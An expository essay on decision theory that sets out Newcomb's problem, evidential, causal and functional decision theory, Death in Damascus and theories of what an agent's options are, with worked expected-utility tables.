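# Predictable choices and what counts as an option in decision theory

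## Predictors, decision theories and the set of options

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. A decision theory is a rule for ranking the acts open to her. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, which mostly agree about ordinary choices. They disagree when there is a predictor, meaning anyone or anything that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before she chooses.

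Predictors also raise a problem about which options a decision theory should compare in the first place. Suppose that a reliable predictor has already forecast that the agent will not do a certain thing. Is doing it still one of her options? Nothing prevents her from doing it, so it seems that it must be. But if the predictor hardly ever errs, it can also seem that the forecast has settled what she will do and left her no alternatives to compare.

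### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case with a predictor comes from William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Radiation Laboratories in California. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, a friend of Newcomb's, and published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick asked readers to imagine a being and to suppose that they have enormous confidence in its power to predict their choices.

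In the now-standard version, the agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. The predictor has already put the million in box B if she forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this, and the predictor can no longer change what is in the box.

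| | Forecast: box B only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Some of these details were changed or added later. According to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), both boxes were opaque in Nozick's version, and he gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. A common figure today is 99%.

The table supports an argument for taking both boxes. Whatever the predictor forecast, an agent who takes both gets $1,000 more than one who takes only box B. Taking both therefore dominates taking one, meaning that it does better in every state of the world, and it is widely held that a rational agent does not take a dominated act. The argument for taking one box is based on the predictor's record, since people who take only box B nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly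 always leave with $1,000.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the conflict arises when the dominated act is correlated with a good state of the world that the act does nothing to bring about. Such cases occur in real life, without a being with strange powers, for instance when a disease and an attractive habit have a common cause.

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, ran its latest survey of the profession in late 2020. In its *Survey Results*, 39.0% of the 1,071 people who answered the question on Newcomb's problem accept or lean towards taking two boxes, 31.2% accept or lean towards taking one, and 30.8% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The 48 respondents who work on decision theory were less evenly split, with 73% favouring two boxes and 21% favouring one.

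### Three readings of "if the act were done"

The theories behind these answers share a formula. For each act *a*, the agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the utility of each outcome (a number for how much she wants it) by its probability if she were to do *a*, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o*, if *a* were done) × U(*o*)

This total is the act's expected utility, and she picks an act for which it is highest. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use this common form to compare three theories, and they trace the whole disagreement to the words "if *a* were done". To evaluate an act, the agent has to imagine a scenario in which she does it, which they call a hypothetical. The theories differ over what she should change when she builds a hypothetical and what she should leave as it is.

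In evidential decision theory (EDT), the probability in the formula is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act, P(*o* | *a*). For each act *a*, the agent imagines learning that she has done it and revises her other beliefs accordingly. She then chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, learning that she had taken only box B would be excellent news, because the million would then almost certainly be in it.

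Critics of EDT reply that evidence and influence are different. If a coin has an unknown bias, heads on one toss is some evidence of heads on the next but does not cause it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent therefore considers only the effects of each act and chooses the act whose effects are best in expectation. Robert Stalnaker suggested the idea in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version in 1978. They replaced the probability of the outcome given the act with the probability of a conditional: if the agent were to do *a*, then *o* would follow. One such conditional is "if she were to take only box B, the predictor would have forecast one box". Her act comes too late to influence the forecast, so this conditional is exactly as probable as a one-box forecast, and so is the matching conditional about taking both boxes.

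There are other versions of CDT. In Lewis's, the agent assigns probabilities to complete hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on her acts, then uses those probabilities to average the value of each act across the hypotheses. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, used graphs with arrows from causes to effects. The agent sets the act directly and updates only what lies downstream of it. All of these versions recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

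Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT). An agent's reasoning takes beliefs and goals as input and returns an act, so one can think of it as carrying out a mathematical function, much as a pocket calculator carries out addition. An agent who follows FDT asks, for each possible act *a*, what would happen if this function returned *a*. She lets everything that depends on the function's output vary with it and chooses the output with the best expected result.

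Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between two systems whose behaviour depends on the same function, whether or not one causes the other. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, but anyone who imagines the sum coming out differently should imagine it differing on both calculators. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green calculator instead. A predictor who works from an accurate model of the agent is related to her as the calculators are related in their sums. So when an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that the predictor foresaw it and left box B empty.

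EDT and FDT both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but for different reasons. They disagree in the smoking lesion case, which supposes that smoking is harmless but that a lesion in the arteries causes a love of smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer. An EDT agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes because smoking does not cause the lesion. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and so stays the same in her hypotheticals whatever her decision function outputs. Defenders of EDT have refinements on which their agent smokes too, usually because she can notice her own craving and so already has the evidence that smoking would give her. The same refinements lead her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

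### How accurate the predictor has to be

Let *q* be the probability that the forecast is correct, and suppose that it is the same for people who take one box and for people who take both. Treat dollars as utility. For an EDT agent, the probability that box B is full is *q* given that she takes only that box, and 1 − *q* given that she takes both. The expected utilities are:

One box: *q* × 1,000,000

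Both boxes: (1 − *q*) × 1,001,000 + *q* × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*q*

Taking one box is better when 2,000,000*q* exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when *q* exceeds 50.05%.

| Accuracy *q* | One box | Both boxes | EDT and FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | both boxes | both boxes |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | tie | both boxes |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 | one box | both boxes |
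| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | one box | both boxes |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box | both boxes |

(Yudkowsky and Soares at one point print $999,000 as the EDT agent's figure for one box at 99%. Their own probabilities give $990,000.)

So a predictor who is barely more accurate than a coin toss is enough. The threshold is low because the prize in box B is a thousand times the prize in box A. In general, with a large prize *M* and a small prize *T*, the threshold is ½ + *T*/(2*M*). If box A held $500,000, the predictor would need to be right more than 75% of the time.

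The argument requires *q* to hold for each act separately, so high overall accuracy is not enough. If 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor who forecasts "both boxes" for everyone will be right 99% of the time. But her forecasts carry no information about anyone, and a person who takes one box will find it empty.

The sums are the same for an FDT agent, but they assume that the predictor achieves her accuracy by tracking what the agent's decision function returns. If she relied instead on a bodily sign that merely correlates with one-boxing, her forecast would be more like the smoking lesion, and FDT would presumably favour taking both boxes. The cases that divide decision theorists usually stipulate a predictor who models the agent's reasoning, which is why EDT and FDT share a column in the table.

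The CDT agent does a different calculation. Let *p* be her probability that box B is full. Her act does not influence the contents, so the same *p* appears in both hypotheticals:

One box: 1,000,000*p*

Both boxes: 1,000,000*p* + 1,000

The difference is $1,000 for any value of *p*, and therefore for any value of *q*. She does not use the dollar figures in the table. She can see that a good predictor will have followed the same reasoning and left the box empty, so *p* ought to be low, and she expects to leave with little more than $1,000. She still takes both boxes, because she thinks leaving box A behind would only cost her another $1,000.

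Defenders of CDT conclude that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, and that this is no argument for becoming irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays people for the act she expects, not for how they reason, so anyone who predictably takes one box can collect the reward. The underlying question is what an agent should suppose about the prediction when considering an act that the predictor did not expect.

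### Where the options come from

The calculations above all started with two acts, which came from the story and not from any of the three theories. Decision theory in general also takes the options as given. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019), a handout for a philosophy course, describes it as taking in options, probabilities and values and producing a recommendation. Kocurek's formal treatment in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* defines a decision situation by its possible states, the agent's degrees of belief about them, a set of options available to her, and a utility function, then presents EDT, CDT and FDT as three ways of scoring the options in that set. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise have the agent maximise over "some finite set" of actions. The formulas don't specify what makes an act available, and so a member of the set.

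In most problems this does no harm, because everyone can see what the options are. The closest the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes to a criterion is a requirement of direct control, under which the principle of maximising utility applies only if the agent can, at will, immediately adopt any of the options being compared. This requirement is meant to exclude long sequences of future choices, which nobody can adopt all at once. But it depends heavily on what "at will" means, and explaining that takes a theory of options.

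Two everyday cases show why it matters. Ruth is in her office at six in the evening when a guard, who thinks the floor is empty, locks the door from outside. She has no key or phone. Clara is at her sick child's bedside in a hospital ward. The door is open and nobody would stop her from leaving, but she is certain to stay the night. Both women are still in their rooms at midnight.

The cases differ in what would happen if each woman were inclined to leave. Ruth would try the handle and find herself still in the office, so she is unable to choose leaving and it is not one of her options. Clara would be in the car park two minutes later, so leaving is one of her options, even though it is certain or nearly certain that she will not choose it.

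At six o'clock, a predictor forecasts that Ruth and Clara will each be in her own room at midnight. Both forecasts are correct, which makes the two cases look alike. But a record of accuracy compares forecasts with what happened, while an agent's ability to do something depends on what would happen if her inclinations were different. No number of correct forecasts bears directly on that, so accuracy and ability can vary independently. A predictor who tossed a coin to decide what to forecast about Ruth would be right half the time, but Ruth's door would still be locked. Clara's door would still be open even if her husband were never wrong about her.

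A correct forecast that Clara will stay does not imply that she cannot leave. It rules out only the combination of the forecast being correct and Clara leaving. Had she been inclined to go, she would have gone, and either the forecast would have been wrong or a good predictor would have noticed the inclination at six o'clock and forecast something else. Ruth, however, is locked in and would have stayed even if she had been inclined to go. The predictor need only look at the lock to forecast Ruth's evening, but she has to know how Clara thinks to forecast Clara's. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, the forecast about Clara is a candidate for subjunctive dependence on her decision, and the forecast about Ruth is not.

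Decision theories give bad results when the set of options is too large or too small. If leaving is included in Ruth's set and going home has the higher utility, every theory will recommend that she leave, which is useless advice. If leaving is excluded from Clara's set, staying has the highest expected utility simply because it is the only option, and no theory could recommend that she leave, even if the ward were on fire. The same would happen in Newcomb's problem if forecasting one choice removed the other from the agent's options. Every agent would then choose correctly by default, and EDT, CDT and FDT would no longer disagree.

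The theories are not entirely neutral on this point, because their formulas respond differently to an agent who is certain of her own choice. Calculating the conditional probability in EDT requires dividing by the probability of the act, which is impossible when that probability is zero. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have the EDT agent ignore any act to which she assigns zero probability. If she begins Newcomb's problem certain that she will take both boxes, she doesn't consider one-boxing and takes both, and if she begins certain that she will take one, she takes one. They credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the observation that an EDT agent with sufficiently extreme beliefs about herself can end up doing anything. Her certainty rules out an act as the locked door does for Ruth, even though her situation is like Clara's.

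CDT does not have this gap. The agent imagines intervening to set her act and traces its effects, which she can do even for an act that she is sure she will not perform. An FDT agent who is quite sure that she will take one box can also evaluate taking both, but she has to imagine her decision function returning a different output on the same input. Which output a function returns on a given input is a mathematical fact, so a different output is as impossible as a different sum for 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory account of how to imagine this. Kocurek argues that the difficulty arises only for an agent who is certain which function describes her own reasoning. People hardly ever are, and for them "if my reasoning had come out differently" describes something possible. An artificial agent with access to its own source code might have that certainty. If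 it follows FDT, all but one of the outputs that it compares are mathematically impossible, yet it has to treat every one of them as an option.

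## Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus with a predictor that never errs

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right about every player. Then everyone who takes only box B finds the million in it, and everyone who takes both boxes finds box B empty, so two of the four combinations in the original table never occur.

| | Forecast: box B only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | never occurs |
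| Agent takes both boxes | never occurs | $1,000 |

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, use this case to argue for taking one box. No player can receive $1,001,000, so a player who takes both boxes hoping for that sum has misunderstood her situation. She can get either $1,000,000 or $1,000, and since she wants as much money as possible, she should take only box B. They think the argument still holds if the predictor has a small error rate, because even then nobody can reliably get $1,001,000.

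### What the missing outcomes rule out

If the predictor has forecast two boxes, it may even seem that taking only box B is no longer one of the player's options. Taking only box B would make the forecast wrong, and the forecast is never wrong.

This does not follow, just as a correct forecast about Clara did not keep her in the ward. A perfect predictor rules out only a two-box forecast followed by a one-box choice. If an accurate photograph shows Clara sitting by her child's bed at nine o'clock, then she was sitting there at nine. She could still have stood up, and then the photograph would have shown her standing.

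A forecast, unlike a photograph, comes before the act. To argue that this matters because the player has no power over the past, one also needs the premise that she has no power over anything the past guarantees. Medieval philosophers debated a similar premise when they asked whether God's omniscience leaves people free, a resemblance that Viger and colleagues also note. The premise would threaten every choice in a deterministic world, whether or not anyone made a forecast.

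Unlike Ruth, the player is not locked in. If she were inclined to take only box B, she would pick it up and leave box A on the table. Taking one box is therefore an option, although given the forecast she is certain not to choose it. The argument for one-boxing also depends on its being an option, because the player can choose between $1,000,000 and $1,000 only if she can choose between taking one box and taking both.

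The same test is less decisive about sums of money. Suppose box B is full and the player is going to take only that box. Her payoff if she were inclined to take both depends on whether box B would still be full. If it would, she would leave with $1,001,000, a sum she could have but reliably does not choose. If the forecast would have differed along with her inclination, she would get $1,000, and she cannot get the larger sum however much she wants it. So one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about which acts are available while disagreeing about what would happen if she took both boxes.

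### Whether the box would have been empty

Gibbard and Harper held that their argument for two-boxing applies unchanged to a perfect predictor. If the million is in box B, the two boxes hold $1,001,000 in total, and the player would get all of it by taking both. Even if nobody who faces a full box ever takes both, the amount of money in front of the player is the same.

The disagreement is about a single conditional. Suppose a woman took only box B and won the million. If she had taken both boxes, would she have got $1,001,000 or $1,000? Viger and colleagues answer $1,000. Philosophers call the conditional behind this answer "backtracking", because it infers a different past from a different act. David Lewis thought that we do not normally read conditionals this way. On his account, we imagine the past just as it was until shortly before the act, and then a very small violation of the laws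 of nature that allows the different act to happen. Box B is still full in the scenario we imagine, so she would have got $1,001,000.

Viger and colleagues object to this with a dilemma they credit to Terence Horgan. If the small violation doesn't change the forecast, the predictor errs, which the problem rules out. If it does change the forecast, the box is empty.

A two-boxer can probably accept the first half of the dilemma. If the stipulation is only that the predictor is right about every actual player, a mistake in an imagined case does not contradict it. Viger and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the predictor's success is no accident, and they agree that two-boxing would be rational against a predictor who had merely been lucky. But even if the laws of nature guarantee her success, the scenario Lewis describes already breaks a law, so it is not very surprising that a prediction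 fails there too.

They argue that a decision is a process extended over time. A golfer's follow-through happens after the ball has left the club, so it cannot affect the ball's flight. Yet a golfer who plans to stop at impact will hit bad shots, because the parts of a swing are not independent. Similarly, they argue, a player's psychology produces both the impression she makes on the predictor and her eventual choice. If a friend whom the predictor never interviewed takes her place at the last minute, they say, the friend should take both boxes. The standard argument gives both women the same advice, and they count this against it.

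The analogy explains why it pays to be a one-boxer, which defenders of CDT already accept. It does less to show that the player's final act affects what is in the box. For a CDT agent, both women should get the same advice, since neither can change the contents.

Michael Dummett, whom Viger and colleagues quote, suggested a way to accept both conditionals. A player who has taken one box and won may be entitled to say that she would have got more by taking both. But before choosing, she would be foolish to ignore how probable it is that she will get only $1,000 if she takes both. On this view, Lewis may be right about how we use conditionals, but we still need to decide which of them should guide a choice. EDT and CDT give opposite answers whether or not the predictor is perfect.

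### Whether a perfect predictor leaves a choice to make

Some people instead reject the set-up. They hold that one cannot stipulate both a perfect predictor and a free choice, so it makes no sense to ask what the player should do. Viger and colleagues concede that the problem is inconsistent with some libertarian accounts of free will, particularly those in which a free decision is completely independent of earlier events. Someone who accepts such an account must say either that the problem is incoherent or that the predictor is supernatural.

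This objection is only as strong as its account of freedom, and decision theory seems to require less freedom than that account does. Advice can be useful only if what the agent does depends on her deliberation. A predictor who accurately follows her deliberation leaves that dependence intact and relies on it to predict what she will do.

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, defends a "no-box" view, on which there is no right choice because the problem is paradoxical. To work out her best move, the player has to consider what the predictor did. But the predictor decided by considering the choice she is now trying to make, so her reasoning is circular. In Slezak's view she is playing against herself, and the predictor only disguises this. Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, also find the problem ill-formed. They argue that its defining circumstances generate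 a regress that prevents anyone from setting it up.

The circle that Slezak describes would be a serious obstacle for an agent who had to work out the forecast before ranking her acts. None of the three theories requires this in Newcomb's problem. The CDT agent prefers taking both boxes by $1,000 whatever the forecast was. An agent who follows EDT or FDT pairs each act with the forecast that would go with it and compares the results. Deliberation therefore ends under all three theories, but in Death in Damascus, discussed below, the CDT agent does reason in a circle.

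### From 99.9% to 100%

In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015), the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that it is irrational to treat an infallible predictor differently from a nearly infallible one, for example by taking both boxes against a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time but only box B against one who is never wrong. He argues that the temptation to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion.

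The expected utilities support him. For an EDT agent, or for an FDT agent whose predictor models her reasoning, they are:

| Accuracy | One box | Both boxes | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | $998,000 | $3,000 | $995,000 |
| 99.9% | $999,000 | $2,000 | $997,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

Raising the predictor's accuracy from 99.9% to 100% adds $2,000 to the advantage of one-boxing, as much as any other increase of a tenth of a percentage point. For a CDT agent, the advantage of two-boxing is $1,000 in every row. A real player could hardly be certain that the predictor is infallible. If she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it is only tossing a coin, and that it is otherwise perfect, she should put its accuracy at 99.95%, even if it is in fact perfect.

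Perfect accuracy differs from near-perfect accuracy in one respect, its effect on the set of options. If an EDT agent knew the forecast, for instance because the boxes were transparent, and was certain that the predictor never errs, she would assign zero probability to the other act and drop it from consideration. With a 99.9% accurate predictor, she would still assign that act some small probability and could evaluate it. Her physical abilities would be the same in both cases. In the standard problem she does not know the forecast, so this difference does not arise.

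### Hypotheticals in which a perfect predictor errs

Yudkowsky and Soares use the perfect predictor to argue against CDT. They imagine stopping a CDT agent as he walks away with his $1,000 and asking what would have happened if he had taken only box B. He answers that he would have left with nothing. His answer assumes that he took one box after the predictor forecast two, which would be a mistake by a predictor he believes to be perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares object that he supposes her to fail at exactly the decision he is now making.

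An FDT agent imagines the forecast changing with her choice, so the predictor is never wrong in her hypotheticals. But they require her decision function to return an output that it does not return, which is also impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the hypotheticals of both theories contain impossibilities, and that the only difference is practical.

The objection that CDT's hypotheticals describe things that cannot happen is therefore weak. The stronger objection is that they lead to bad choices. Newcomb's problem alone cannot show that CDT chooses badly, because two-boxers think the predictor pays people for being irrational. So Yudkowsky and Soares turn to a case in which the predictor punishes people whatever they choose.

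### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper made the story of Death in Damascus popular among decision theorists. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he will come for him tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides through the night to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

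In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death works from an appointment book that lists people, days and places, which he filled in after perfectly forecasting everyone's movements. The agent dies if she is in the listed city tomorrow and otherwise survives, which is worth $1,000,000 to her. Fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and she knows all of this.

The figures depend on what counts as zero. Here $0 is the value of dying in Damascus without having paid for the journey.

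| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent flees to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

EDT and FDT both recommend staying. If she stays, Death will be in Damascus and she gets $0. If she flees, he will be in Aleppo and she gets −$1,000, because she still dies and has also paid the fare.

A CDT agent treats Death's destination as independent of her act. Let *d* be her probability that the book says Damascus. Then:

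Stay: 1,000,000 × (1 − *d*)

Flee: 1,000,000*d* − 1,000

Suppose she begins 90% sure that she will stay. She knows that Death forecasts perfectly, so she is also 90% sure that he will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so she wants to flee. But once she expects to flee, she expects Death in Aleppo, so staying looks better.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain how James Joyce, a defender of CDT, deals with this. The agent should not act on her first calculation, because its result is itself new evidence about what she will do and so about where Death will be. She becomes somewhat more confident of the act that looks better, without becoming certain of it, and calculates again. She repeats this until the calculation no longer changes her beliefs, which happens when the two acts are equally good:

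1,000,000 × (1 − *d*) = 1,000,000*d* − 1,000

*d* = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 50.05%

At this point she is 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee. The small excess on the side of staying makes up for the cost of the journey. (Soares and Levinstein value life at $1,000 and the journey at $1, which gives the same percentages.)

These percentages describe what she should believe, and causal decision theorists disagree about what she should then do. According to Soares and Levinstein, Joyce permits either act, and also lets her decide by tossing a coin of any bias. Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT tells her only what to believe and leaves open which acts are rational. Soares and Levinstein assume she tosses a mental coin whose bias matches her beliefs. She can't predict how this coin will land, but Death can.

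So she dies in either city, and nearly half the time she has also paid $1,000 to go to Aleppo. On average she ends with −$499.50, while EDT and FDT agents end with $0. Yet at the stable point CDT assigns each act a value of 1,000,000 × 0.4995 = $499,500. Yudkowsky and Soares give this value as $500,500, without saying what they count as zero. Their figure is right if dying in Aleppo after paying for the journey counts as $0, which adds $1,000 to every entry in the table. The choice of baseline does not affect which act is best.

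Gibbard and Harper thought the instability is inherent in the agent's situation, because whichever city she chooses, she would have lived if she had chosen the other. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the instability appears only if she imagines changing her decision while Death's book stays the same.

Both cities remain options throughout, since she would reach Aleppo if she were inclined to go there. But if forecasts track inclinations, she is unable to choose "Go where Death is not", because an inclination to go to either city would send Death there too. On Lewis's reading of the conditional, one of the two cities is safe and she could go there, but she never does.

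### A coin that Death cannot predict

In a case that Soares and Levinstein credit to Ahmed, someone offers her a truly random coin for $1. If she buys it, she stays on heads and flees on tails. In their telling, Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but can only guess how it will land. Unlike in the earlier version, the world can't be fully deterministic, and Death perfectly predicts only the choices she makes without the coin.

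The coin adds a third act to her set of options. A mental coin or a computer's pseudorandom numbers would not add one, because Death can work out the result in advance and write the right city in his book. An agent therefore has randomising as an option only if she has access to something the predictor cannot foresee.

With the coin she has a 50% chance of survival and a 50% chance of paying for the journey, and she has certainly spent a dollar:

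0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = $499,499

| Act | Value given what Death can foresee | CDT value at the stable point |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $499,500 |
| Flee | −$1,000 | $499,500 |
| Buy the coin | $499,499 | $499,499 |

EDT and FDT agents buy the coin because doing so is worth almost half a million dollars more than anything else they can do. The CDT agent declines it because she calculates that buying would leave her one dollar worse off. On the baseline that Yudkowsky and Soares use, she values declining at $500,500 and buying at $500,499.

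She would also decline at any other value of *d*, because she values the coin toss at the average of staying and fleeing, minus a dollar, and an average is never higher than the larger of the two. If the coin were free, she would be indifferent at the stable point and would still prefer one of the cities everywhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she therefore chooses as if she had at least an even chance of survival without the coin, while believing that she will certainly die without it. They call this wildly irrational. They also think that someone could use such choices to extract money from her repeatedly, though they do not construct the bets.

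None of this requires Death to be infallible, and Soares and Levinstein call that stipulation inessential. If Death were right 99.9% of the time about either act, staying would be worth $1,000 and the coin would still be worth $499,499. For EDT and FDT agents, the coin is worth buying for a dollar once Death's accuracy exceeds about 50.05%.

Newcomb's problem also needs a rule about random choices. Nozick supplied one in 1969, under which the predictor leaves box B empty after forecasting that the player will randomise. Without such a rule, a player could exploit a predictor who fills the box whenever one-boxing is the more likely choice. If the player uses a random device that selects one box 51% of the time and both boxes 49% of the time, the predictor fills the box, and the player expects $1,000,000 + 0.49 × $1,000 = $1,000,490, which is more than she would get by taking one box. Under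 Nozick's rule, the box is empty and she expects $490. She can still randomise, but the rule makes this a bad option for an agent who follows EDT or FDT. Death cannot use such a rule, because he has to be in one city or the other.

### How causal decision theorists can answer

A CDT agent can defend refusing the coin with the reasoning she uses in Newcomb's problem. The entry in Death's book is already there. She will end up in one of two cities either way, and the coin does nothing to move Death out of either. Her dollar buys good evidence that she will survive, but no influence over where Death goes. The reasoning is consistent, but many people who find it convincing in Newcomb's problem may find it hard to accept when refusing the coin means certain death. Soares and Levinstein doubt that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse the coin if they were really in Damascus.

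Another answer is to revise the theory. Soares and Levinstein present the coin as a counterexample to the versions of CDT that Joyce and Arntzenius defend. They accept that a different version might recommend buying the coin, so they add a case intended to cover every standard version. The agent can stay in Damascus for free, go to Aleppo for free, or climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. Survival is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

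| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than either alternative in every column, so a CDT agent will not climb. She dies in one of the cities and gets $0. EDT and FDT agents expect Death to be wherever they go, so they climb and get $500.

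This case avoids the complications about stable beliefs, but it brings back the structure of Newcomb's problem, in which a dominated act does better because of an accurate forecast. A two-boxer who is content to leave with $1,000 can take the same view of Olympus. Soares and Levinstein reply that intuitions are less divided about cases like these than about Newcomb's problem, so the force of the example depends on whether readers share their reaction.

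Two-boxers can also give up the principle of dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use counterexamples to argue that the causal version of the principle is false. They still recommend taking both boxes, on the basis of a principle that connects rational choice with guidance and with maximising actual value. If they are right, a two-boxer does not have to reject the climb merely because it is dominated, though she would still need another way to decide whether to make it.

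## The hiker at the creek and the hidden intervener: when an agent is unable to choose

The agents in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus know what they can do. The player can pick up one box or two, and the traveller can ride to Aleppo. Outside such stories, people are often unsure or wrong about what they can do, which makes it harder to say what their options are.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, describes a hiker called Jane who comes to a creek. She is in fact able to ford it, walk upstream to look for an easier crossing, or turn back. Fording has the highest expected utility, because she could then carry on without a detour. But the water is fast and comes up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts she can get across.

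Hedden thinks it is false that Jane ought to ford the creek, and the expected utility formula shows how the problem arises. Fording the creek includes reaching the other side, so when Jane imagines fording it, she imagines not drowning. Using invented figures, suppose that getting across is worth 10 to her, the detour 6, turning back 0 and drowning −100, and that she gives herself a 60% chance of getting across if she tries.

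| What Jane evaluates | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fording the creek | 1 × 10 | 10 |
| Deciding to ford the creek | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) | −34 |
| Walking upstream | 1 × 6 | 6 |
| Turning back | 1 × 0 | 0 |

The possibility that matters most to her, trying and failing, has no weight in the first row. CDT does no better than EDT, since under either theory she imagines a scenario in which she succeeds.

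### Hedden's three requirements

Options must be restricted somehow. The formula assigns an expected utility to any proposition, including that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, and nobody ought to bring that about now. The obvious restriction, which Hedden attributes to Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis, is that an agent's options are whatever she is actually able to do.

He objects that a theory of rational choice should guide an agent who is uncertain about the world, support criticism of people who choose badly, and predict what a rational person will do. If Jane's options are whatever she can in fact do, the theory fails at all three. She is in no position to know that she can ford the creek, so she can't know that she ought to. Nobody would call her irrational for staying out of the water, and nobody who knew about her doubts would predict that she would wade in.

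Hedden also imagines Twin Jane, who has exactly the same beliefs and desires but is too weak to ford her own creek. It would be odd to tell one of them to ford and the other to go home, when neither can tell which of the two she is. So he sets three requirements:

- Ability: if something is an option for an agent, she is able to do it.
- Belief: if something is an option for her, she believes that she is able to do it.
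- State of mind: if something is an option for her, it is an option for anyone with the same beliefs and desires.

Other simple accounts fail at least one of these. If options are what the agent believes she can do, an overconfident hiker ought to ford a creek that would drown her. If they are what she knows she can do, two equally confident hikers have different options whenever only one of them is right.

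Hedden answers that an agent's options are the decisions she is able to make at the time. Jane should compare deciding to ford the creek with deciding to walk upstream and, on the figures above, decide to walk upstream. The proposal also gives a sensible account of Ruth, whose office door the guard has locked. Leaving is not an option for her, but until she finds out about the lock, deciding to leave is an option and probably a good one.

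Whether this meets the requirements depends on which decisions a person can make. On a view that Hedden takes from Michael Bratman, she can make any decision unless she believes it would be ineffective. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle supports this view. Someone offers her a large sum if she decides now that in an hour she will drink a toxin that will make her ill for a while. She gets the money for the decision even if she never drinks. Since she expects to change her mind later, it seems that she cannot make the decision. On another view, she must positively believe that the decision would be effective. On a third, her desires matter too, so a deep aversion to murder could leave her unable to decide to commit one. On each of these views, what she can decide depends only on her beliefs and desires, and Hedden concludes that decisions satisfy all three requirements.

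The proposal also has the advantage of counting the bad consequences of deciding itself. Suppose a man would like to skip church, and believes that God punishes people who decide to stay away but forgives those who oversleep. Staying at home may look attractive to him if he would probably do it by oversleeping. But he is now making a decision, and deciding to stay at home looks terrible to him.

### Certainty and control

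The belief requirement may be too weak. In *Options for Decision Theory*, Mullen (2018) imagines two levers that each deliver $100 when pulled. Lever B sometimes jams, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will jam now. Pulling either lever has an expected value of $100, so the theory permits her to pull either, although she should obviously pull A. The same problem would arise if the chance of a jam were only 1%. Mullen concludes that an option must be something the agent is certain she can do, a rule that Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, credits to Jeffrey and to Jordan Howard Sobel.

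People are rarely certain of such things. Jane might have a heart attack in the next second. Mullen therefore relaxes the rule by setting aside dangers that would prevent all the acts alike, since these do not affect the ranking.

A more serious difficulty is that people can be certain but wrong about what they can do. Mullen shows that requiring both certainty and ability can make a terrible act the agent's only option. Suppose there are three levers. The agent can pull A or B but not C, but she is certain that she can pull B or C but not A. Pulling B would be terrible, while pulling either of the others would be excellent. Only B meets both requirements, so she ought to pull it on this view.

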